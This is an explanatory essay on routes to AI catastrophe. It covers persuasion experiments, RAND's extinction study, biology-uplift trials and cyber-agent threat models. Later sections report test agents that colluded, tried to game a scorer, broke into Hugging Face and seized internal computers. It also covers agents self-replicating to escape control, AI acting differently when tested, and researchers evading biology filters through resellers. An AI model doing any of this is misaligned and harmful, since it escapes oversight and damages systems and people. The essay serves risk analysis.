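A chatbot can answer a person's particular objections, and nobody else sees what it writes. It can be very persuasive when people agree to discuss a political question with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the proposal by text with either an AI or a human, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite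 debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very bad at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

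*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points to its effect, which is some reassurance for anyone who fears that AI will find each person's psychological weak spot. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A small, freely available model could roughly match a much larger commercial one if the researchers trained a second model to pick its most persuasive replies, so mass persuasion will not remain limited to a few companies.

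In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part and assigned the political topics they discussed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

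In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income. The researchers chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs and money.

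Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from -1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert argument may have had no effect on this measure. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

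The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics to talk about, but 40% of the covert chatbot's users still never saw a mention. The mentions were also brief, with 54 words on the subject in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A chatbot that persuades by presenting many facts cannot easily do so while helping someone with an unrelated task, such as planning a holiday.

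Velez and colleagues also tested, in effect, whether small doses of persuasion add up. They used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted opportunities had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they changed their minds no more. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. The study lasted only eight weeks and the chatbot was only instructed to persuade, so a longer campaign, or one using a model trained to persuade, might still have a larger effect. But the whole pathway assumes that small doses add up, and the best test of that assumption so far is evidence against it.

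The chatbot also did not stay completely hidden. Its users rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. The differences were just over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, too small to notice in a single user but detectable in an average over many.

### Choosing what a feed shows

Someone who controls a social media feed can put more or fewer angry posts at the top by changing the ranking. They don't need to write any themselves, because users already produce plenty.

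*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants agreed to install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model scored political posts for signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic rules, such as support for political violence. For one week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

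On a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The extension added only about 11 posts a day to the second group's feeds, when participants saw an average of 158. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, although they all knew they had installed an extension.

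This is the strongest evidence that small, unnoticed changes can affect how people feel. But the confidence intervals only narrowly exclude zero, and the researchers took their final measurements the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that switching users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues think their experiment worked because it targeted hostile posts directly.

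To use this method, an AI system would need to control the ranking or at least have the job of adjusting it. If a company trained a ranking system to keep users engaged, and hostile posts engaged them, the system would promote hostility as a side effect, even without a goal of dividing people. In this experiment, political posts got more likes and shares than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

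### How much a one-point shift could change

Suppose a covert campaign reaches 20 million voters and moves them by 1 point, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. That is 200,000 people. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, for a total of 400,000.

That would be enough to decide some elections. Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016 because he led by a total of about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Only about a tenth of American voters lived in those states, so if the 20 million were a cross-section of the country, about 2 million of them would have lived there. Of those, 20,000 would have switched, moving the combined margin by 40,000 votes, about half of Trump's lead. To change the result, the operator would have had to know in advance which states would be close and concentrate on them.

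The table shows how much the figure of 200,000 depends on what one assumes. Each line starts from the same 20 million people.

| Assumption | People who change sides |
|---|---|
| The campaign moves opinion by 1 point | 200,000 |
| The true effect is at the top of the confidence interval (3.7 points) | 740,000 |
| The true effect is at the bottom (-1.6 points) | 320,000 in the wrong direction |
| The 1-point effect fades to about 15% of its original size | 30,000 |
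| The campaign persuades openly (21 points), but only 1% of users have the conversation | 42,000 |

The line about fading is based on a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after people talked to it. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. Fading matters less to someone who wants to win a vote, because the campaign can run until election day. An operator who wanted lasting opposition to AI regulation would have to keep campaigning, which would give people more chances to notice.

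The last line shows that open persuasion would change as many minds as the covert kind if only one user in 21 had the conversation, so covert persuasion may not be the best choice. Even that share may be hard to reach. In late September 2026, a few weeks before congressional elections, only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

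The sum also assumes that there is no opposition. Voters hear from parties, newspapers and friends as well as chatbots, and a rival campaign of equal strength could cancel the shift. A sceptic replying to 80,000 Hours similarly argued that if one AI system gains power slowly, others with different goals have time to appear and get in its way. Discovery could damage the campaign more than any rival. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as baseball, and this became a news story instead of quietly changing opinion.

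For a real election, 200,000 is probably too high. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which people hold weak opinions. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a prominent election, though they say an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

### From changed opinions to catastrophe

Even a campaign that decided an election would be several steps from a catastrophe. The new government would have to drop or block a rule about AI that would otherwise have stopped a dangerous system, and such a system would have to exist and take advantage of the rule's absence. The experiments measured opinions about policies, feelings towards a political party and gifts to charity, so they didn't test any of these steps.

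Few laws depend on a single percentage point of public support. Legislators also listen to donors, officials and their own parties, and a government can regulate AI after an accident even if voters were uninterested beforehand. Manipulating the public could still delay regulation, which would matter a great deal if dangerous systems arrived in the meantime. Manipulation could therefore contribute to a disaster, but something else would have to bring it about.

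Deeper conflict has the same weakness. An angrier public would make it harder for leaders to back down in a crisis like Critch and Tsimerman's drone war. But even if a hostile feed can produce three years' worth of polarisation in a week, Americans have been through decades of polarisation without a second civil war.

Recruiting helpers is a more plausible use of persuasion, because an AI system might need only a few. 80,000 Hours suggests that an AI system might deceive the people who could shut it down. These people would talk to it directly and at length, so the large effects of open conversation are a better guide than the 1-point shift. In the debating experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans of various skill levels.

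Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 several months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either. The lack of a detectable later effect is only slightly reassuring, because an employee would have to copy a model's files for it only once. But giving a little more to charity is very different from committing a crime that could lead to prison.

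Hiring, paying or threatening people can also be an easier way to get their help than changing their beliefs. The staff of the Russian research centre in Latin America apparently worked in good faith for an employer who did not exist. In Critch and Tsimerman's last story, even the AI system that runs a social media service resorts to cash and threats. If an AI system ever recruits people for something terrible, it will more likely hire or deceive a handful of them than persuade a whole nation.

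### Testing claims about hidden influence

A forecast that AI will secretly manipulate public opinion is hard to refute. Investigators could confirm it by finding a campaign, but if they find none, a believer can reply that the campaign is well hidden.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain chatbot is secretly promoting a political view. Auditors examine it with a method that would catch 80% of such campaigns and never raises a false alarm, and they find nothing. The probability of a hidden campaign falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. If the person instead believes that no audit could ever catch the campaign, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the probability stays at 10%. Audits then provide no evidence either way, so the belief has to rest entirely on general arguments about what AI systems could do and why they would do it.

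Most real campaigns would leave traces, which differ between the three means. A chatbot that argues for something leaves traces in its answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and watch for answers that become more political. But AI models can often tell a test from real use, so a misaligned system might answer auditors fairly but not other users. Auditors could reduce this problem by also studying real conversations that users volunteer.

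Investigators can detect false accounts by their coordination. OpenAI linked two Chinese networks partly because accounts from both had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that post dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. A well-designed swarm would vary its timing and its accounts' histories, but the accounts would still have to work toward the same goal to achieve anything. Human operators also leave paperwork, such as the reports that the Russians wrote with ChatGPT, and a swarm with no staff would leave less of it.

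A biased feed is the hardest of the three to detect from outside, because every post in it can be genuine and each user sees a different selection. The best test would be an experiment in which the platform gives some randomly chosen users a neutral ranking and checks whether their opinions come to differ from everyone else's. Researchers could do the same without the platform's help, using a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues built.

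The known campaigns failed, but they may not be representative. OpenAI sees only the operators who use its products, and it says that Chinese operations emphasise models they can run on their own computers. The most careless operators are also the most likely to get caught. An undetected campaign might have worked much better than those that attracted only a handful of likes.

Staying hidden still limits how much a campaign can plausibly achieve. To change more minds, a chatbot has to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and both make it easier to detect. Forecasts of small, hidden effects are therefore believable, as are forecasts of large effects that people notice. Anyone who predicts effects that are both huge and hidden needs to explain how the operator would avoid this trade-off. Feed ranking is the most likely way to avoid it, since it affected people's feelings without most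 of them noticing, but even then the researchers detected the change within a week.

A forecaster can also make the claim testable by committing to details. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2028, independent auditors will find that a leading chatbot's answers about AI regulation favour its maker more than they did in 2026. Auditors could test this by saving the chatbot's 2026 answers and asking the same questions again.

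## Pandemics, nuclear war and deliberate warming: RAND's test of three routes to extinction

Famine and propaganda are unlikely to kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, researchers at RAND examined whether an AI system could instead wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or gases that heat the planet. RAND is an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war.

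### How the test worked

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it by trying to describe one, because a single convincing scenario would prove them wrong.

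Finding such a scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would show only that three people had found none among the routes they checked. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that might well work isn't enough.

The team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They also didn't estimate the probability of extinction. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and Vermeer doubts that such numbers help policymakers.

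The collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction in this test. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so an attacker would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million to leave fewer than 5,000.

### Nuclear weapons

The researchers considered three ways in which AI could lead to a nuclear launch, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. A government could deliberately give AI a part in the decision to fire. An AI system could deceive the people who make that decision, with messages that make an enemy seem more threatening or falsified technical data. Or it could take control of the weapons without permission, most likely through computer networks, if safeguards had weakened.

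All three require somebody to make a mistake, by delegating the decision, believing the false warning or neglecting the safeguards. ABC News reports that the researchers concluded AI could not cause a nuclear launch "at present" because command systems have strict safeguards. That conclusion could stop being true without any advance in AI, since a government could change its procedures and keep the change secret.

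The team's other argument doesn't depend on safeguards. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads in total. For an AI system to kill everyone by firing them all, each would have to kill about 680,000 people on average, several times the death toll at Hiroshima, and much of humanity is too spread out for that. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI system aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Cold and famine would kill many survivors of the explosions, but probably not all of them. The researchers therefore found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route.

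RAND's researchers were more confident in their judgment about extinction than anyone should be about the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how AI could make such a war more likely without controlling any nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers deter each other because each expects to be able to strike back after an attack, partly with missiles on submarines that the enemy can't find. If AI made it much easier to locate submarines, missiles and warheads, a country could hope to destroy its rival's weapons first and suffer little retaliation. Autonomous weapons could have a similar effect by quickly disabling the rival's command systems.

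The rival would know this too, and might disperse its weapons, put them on higher alert or fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. It could do all this even if the AI worked poorly, because it would be reacting to what it feared the other side could do. A war that humans chose to start for these reasons is more plausible than a launch by a rogue machine, and it doesn't require misalignment or deception.

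### Engineered pathogens

To cause extinction, an attacker's disease would have to reach practically everyone and kill practically everyone it reaches. If a disease reaches a share r of a population N and kills a share k of those it reaches, N × (1 − r × k) people survive. The table applies this formula to a population of 8.2 billion.

| Share of people the disease reaches | Share of those it kills | Survivors |
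|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 82 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99% | 100% | 820,000 |
| 99% | 100% | 82 million |
| 99% | 99.99% | 83 million |

The first column is the bigger problem for an attacker. Vermeer's team thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. But communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and an attacker would still have to infect these people or kill them another way. If it missed one person in a hundred, tens of millions would survive.

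An AI system would also need either human help or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world, according to the researchers, as quoted by The Sociable. ABC News reports that they pictured people overseeing and carrying out the attack. These people would have to want everyone dead, including themselves, or not understand what they were working on.

The researchers couldn't determine whether this route was a likely extinction risk, but they wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

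Early detection matters a great deal, because communities can't isolate themselves from a disease they don't know about. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses a well-known scenario in which a biological weapon spreads around the world before anyone notices. He replies that continuously sequencing viruses in enough places would probably detect such a weapon. The scenario also assumes very rapid technical progress by 2030, which Buterin argues would help people deploy defences quickly.

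This is a fair objection to any story in which only the attacker's technology improves. But an attacker can wait until it is ready, and governments would have to install the detectors before it attacks. Buterin himself notes how slowly they work today.

### How much AI helps people make pathogens

The pathogen route also has the most new evidence since RAND's report. Researchers use the term "uplift" to mean how much more someone can do with AI than without it.

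*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the making of a virus. All the participants had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials they needed. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

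Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it. The AI group did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it does make a very large one unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models.

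This surprised people who had looked only at test scores. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). In the trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the beginners couldn't tell they were wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show what to do with your hands.

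AI helps beginners much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that experience made a difference, but they could check only one task, and most of their participants were beginners.

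Trained biologists are therefore the bigger worry, and nobody seems to have run a comparable laboratory trial with them. Such a trial would also have to use newer models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and concludes that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon.

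Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with an automated filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August 2026 the company narrowed the filter, which cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. This makes Fable 5 useless for professional drug research, which is costly for a company that hopes to sell AI to biologists. Anthropic evidently takes its own assessment seriously, though a capability assessment is weaker evidence than a trial.

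Before Reflection, another AI developer, released its Beam model in November 2026, a small trial tested whether Beam gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection used them as one input in judging how much risk the release would add.

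Asking what a new model adds makes sense, because withholding it achieves little if an equally helpful one is already available, but small increases can add up. If every developer accepts a model that helps 10% more than the last one, then after ten releases the newest model helps about 2.6 times as much as the first, although no single release looked dangerous. A trial as small as Reflection's would also be very unlikely to detect a 10% difference.

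### Attempts to misuse AI for biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" evade its controls, and says the cases do not show that a biological threat is imminent.

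Anthropic's filters worked in two of the cases. In the first, they blocked requests for help with a funding application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The requests came through a platform that resold access to AI models in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and began using another company's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. In the second case, the filters confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help.

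The other three cases went largely unblocked. In one, a customer of another reseller used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Opus 5 also answers the questions that Fable 5 isn't allowed to answer. The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms, which can't spread from person to person and so couldn't start a pandemic.

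These cases show that a filter has limited use when a vaccine researcher and a weapons programme can ask the same question. Anthropic proposes giving access to its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has verified. This would do little to stop a state that can vouch for its own scientists, or anyone who can get a comparable model elsewhere.

The new evidence is mostly about the first step of the pathogen route, making a dangerous pathogen. It gives good reason to worry about a pandemic that kills millions. It is much weaker evidence of an extinction risk, because RAND's main obstacle comes at the end, when the last isolated communities have shut themselves away.

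### Deliberate warming

RAND's researchers found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it. People could move, as far as the poles if necessary, and carbon dioxide is too weak a greenhouse gas to make the whole planet uninhabitable.

But factories can make much more powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale, and these gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes would make the Earth too hot for people to survive anywhere. The world produces more plastic than that every year.

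Unlike a disease, heat reaches people who isolate themselves, so deliberate warming avoids the main obstacle to the pathogen route. But an AI system would have to direct chemical manufacturing on a huge scale, which today requires many factories and thousands of workers and suppliers. It would also have to conceal the gases and its reasons for making them, perhaps by stockpiling them and releasing them all at once.

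Suppose the AI needed 300 million tonnes of gas and took ten years to make it. It would have to make 30 million tonnes a year, equal to about two fifths of the world's aluminium output, with no real customers. In 2018, scientists discovered from air measurements alone that someone was illegally producing a banned ozone-depleting gas, with emissions of roughly ten thousand tonnes a year. If the AI's secret factories leaked just 0.1% of their output, they would emit three times as much.

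The researchers call deliberate warming a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they also say it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The method seems physically capable of killing everyone, but they hadn't shown that an AI system could carry it out or add much to what a determined government could already do.

### Four things an AI system would need

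The researchers identified four requirements that apply to all three routes. Without any one of them, they concluded, the attempt would fail.

To cause extinction by any of RAND's three routes, an AI system would first need to aim for it. Vermeer says none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. A system that only wanted power would have no reason to keep hunting survivors once nobody could threaten it. Not every pathway requires this aim. In Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story, nearly everyone dies although nobody intends it.

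It would also need control over physical systems, such as missile launchers, laboratories or chemical plants. Software that can only write text has to get people to act for it, so it would need to persuade or deceive them and avoid detection until it was too late to stop it. The experiments on persuasion suggest that AI systems have come closer to meeting this requirement than the other three, although no experiment has tested whether AI can persuade people to do anything close to helping with mass murder.

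Finally, the AI would need to keep running without people. Extinction takes more work after society begins to collapse, and by then the people who run power stations and repair data centres would be dead or in hiding. The researchers expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* (2025) records an optimistic argument that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can sustain itself, so an AI system that destroyed civilisation would stop running while some people survived.

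This argument holds as long as AI depends on human workers, but it doesn't show that AI always will. An AI system that understood the problem could wait until machines could run an economy by themselves, as the one in Critch and Tsimerman's last story does. Robots that can build and repair power stations, chip factories and other robots would weaken RAND's case more than a better chatbot would. They would also give an AI system the physical abilities it needs for the other routes. Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly create an AI system that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

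### Objections to the test

RAND's researchers chose the three routes, but a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to them. It might find a method that no human has thought of, or an easier way around an obstacle that looks insurmountable to the researchers. Vermeer leaves himself open to this criticism when he says that humans are too numerous and dispersed for AI to kill with "any tools hypothetically at its disposal", because a study of three routes can't support a claim about all possible tools.

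In RAND's defence, if a critic's case rests entirely on weapons from unknown science, governments have nothing to inspect or regulate, and no evidence could prove the claim wrong. The report is best read more narrowly than Vermeer's sentence, as saying that extinction by these three means would be very hard with technology that people understand.

However, the researchers note that an attacker could use more than one method. A pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors gathered. The researchers also point out that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow much later.

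A more basic objection is that the test may have events in the wrong order. RAND imagines an AI system attacking a world that can still resist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) instead treats loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and extinction as the likely consequence. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take control. Japan, for example, surrendered in 1945 with more than 95% of its people alive. An AI system that already governed the world would not need to hide from inspectors, could order the factories to be built and would have centuries to find any remaining survivors.

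If this is right, the obstacles RAND counted matter mainly before the takeover, and the important question is how an AI system could gain control, which the report doesn't answer. But the objection also has to explain why a system already in control would kill people who could no longer threaten it. It might do so to take their land or energy, or it might leave them alive and powerless. Leaving them powerless would still be an existential catastrophe, although it would count as survival under RAND's test.

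The test also counts a pandemic that kills 99% of humanity as survival, because 82 million people remain. Vermeer's team chose this standard to take the word "extinction" literally. RAND has studied lesser disasters elsewhere, and its *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) introduces a report on six hazards that could set civilisation back, including AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics. People may misapply the 2025 verdicts. For example, someone who hears that AI can't cause extinction with nuclear weapons may wrongly conclude that AI in nuclear command is safe.

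Vermeer rejects calls to halt AI development. He argues that people care a great deal about AI's benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which his team declined to estimate. Readers will probably agree with him if they take "we cannot rule out the possibility" to mean one chance in a million, but probably not if they take it to mean one in ten.

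His proposals don't depend on that number. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for new diseases and funding research on AI safety. Each would make one of RAND's routes harder, and the first three would do so even against a human attacker without AI.

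## Attacks on computer networks and power systems

RAND's researchers concluded that an AI system could not kill everyone without control over physical systems. Computers already run many of the systems that keep people alive, including power grids, water pumps and fuel pipelines. An AI system that broke into those computers could do a lot of harm without robots or human helpers.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe this pathway in unusual detail because they found earlier accounts of loss of control too vague. They argue that AI agents that armed forces would build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction could escape control and cause a catastrophe short of extinction. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. Under the definition they use, the 2004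 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, is near the bottom of the catastrophic range.

### Why states would build cyber agents

Governments already use cyberattacks to threaten one another's infrastructure, because harming civilians puts pressure on an enemy. Dubber and Lazar therefore expect military AI agents to target electricity, fuel and water. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that strikes back automatically if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts its connections. Such an agent would appeal to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Governments that fear falling behind may then deploy agents before testing them properly.

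If such an agent escaped, it would already have the purpose and the tools to attack a power grid. Dubber and Lazar's scenario therefore needs no explanation of why a machine would come to want this, unlike many stories about misalignment.

However, a dead-hand deterrent works only if enemies know about it and believe in it, and once a country reveals which software flaws its agent exploits, its enemies can fix them. Dubber and Lazar make the same point about disclosure to explain why nobody could verify a ban.

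Some evidence suggests that armed forces want autonomy in their networks. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Kott (2018) argued that autonomous agents would probably have to become the main fighters in cyber defence, although AI at the time was not capable enough. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that researchers at Google and Anthropic have described government and criminal hackers using swarms of agents to automate attacks. Automating an attack is still a smaller step than letting a machine choose the target.

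Dubber and Lazar went through the seven standard stages of a cyberattack to show that the technology was close. They found AI tools for every stage except the last, in which the agent decides by itself what to do with its access. In their illustration, an agent learns that officials will print a country's electoral records a week before a vote, so it wipes the records eight days before the vote. The illustration leaves out the step that would kill people, which is using control of a computer to break the machinery attached to it.

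### How an agent could spread and survive

An agent might escape when an operation went wrong or while its developers were still testing it. A rogue military drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs only computers and electricity, so Dubber and Lazar think a rogue agent could last much longer by copying itself to other machines. It could also split its model into pieces and keep several copies of each on computers in different countries. If defenders shut down some of the computers, the rest would replace what was missing. Defenders would have to find every fragment to be sure they had won, and removing them all might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

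Running a model this way would be very slow. A language model produces text roughly a word at a time, and for each word the calculation must pass through the model's layers in order. If a model's 60 layers were spread across 60 hijacked devices, and each handover took a tenth of a second, each word would take six seconds and a thousand words of planning would take 100 minutes. Dubber and Lazar accept that such delays limit what an agent could do, but expect engineers to reduce them within a few years.

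They also suggest that an agent could put full copies only on powerful machines, such as idle clusters of AI chips, and leave tiny programs everywhere else. They note that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without timely detection, so copying a model might go unnoticed. This is a reasonable answer, but restricting full copies to powerful machines makes the defenders' search easier. The tiny programs could not plan by themselves, so defenders could concentrate on the far smaller number of computers able to run the model.

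Critics also say that AI agents are too brittle to survive on unfamiliar networks. Dubber and Lazar reply that in 2017 two worms with no intelligence, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread worldwide and caused more than $14 billion in damage. But a researcher largely stopped WannaCry on its first day because the worm could not change its behaviour in response, and Dubber and Lazar's pathway depends on an agent that could.

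### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest thing to a real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

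OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack, and meant each agent to work alone. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among them. On July 8, a stuck agent left a request for help where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

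They seem to have been trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automatic scorer to check their method too. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check their method, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The agents divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A few refused to join, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

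The harm was small. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and took passwords and keys to its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the public models or datasets on the site. The company had to rebuild some machines and replace the stolen credentials. According to Elastic, a security company, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets.

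The attack wound down partly by luck. Early on July 12, many agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. Other agents kept going inside OpenAI's network and gained full control of a group of research computers. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

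OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May 12, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. In early July another team rebuilt the system that held the messages because the agents had overloaded it. The rebuild erased the agents' message board, but the team did not understand what the board was, and the agents had a new one by July 8.

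OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators also calls it that in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thinks it might be the last one people get. Anthropic announced at about the same time that its models had also reached real computer systems during tests, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

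### What the incident adds to Dubber and Lazar's case

The table compares the incident with each link in their pathway.

| Link | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| States build agents to attack infrastructure. | None. A company was running a test. |
| Agents carry out a long attack without human direction. | Strong. Hundreds of agents did so for days. |
| Agents escape their developer's control. | Strong, though OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards. |
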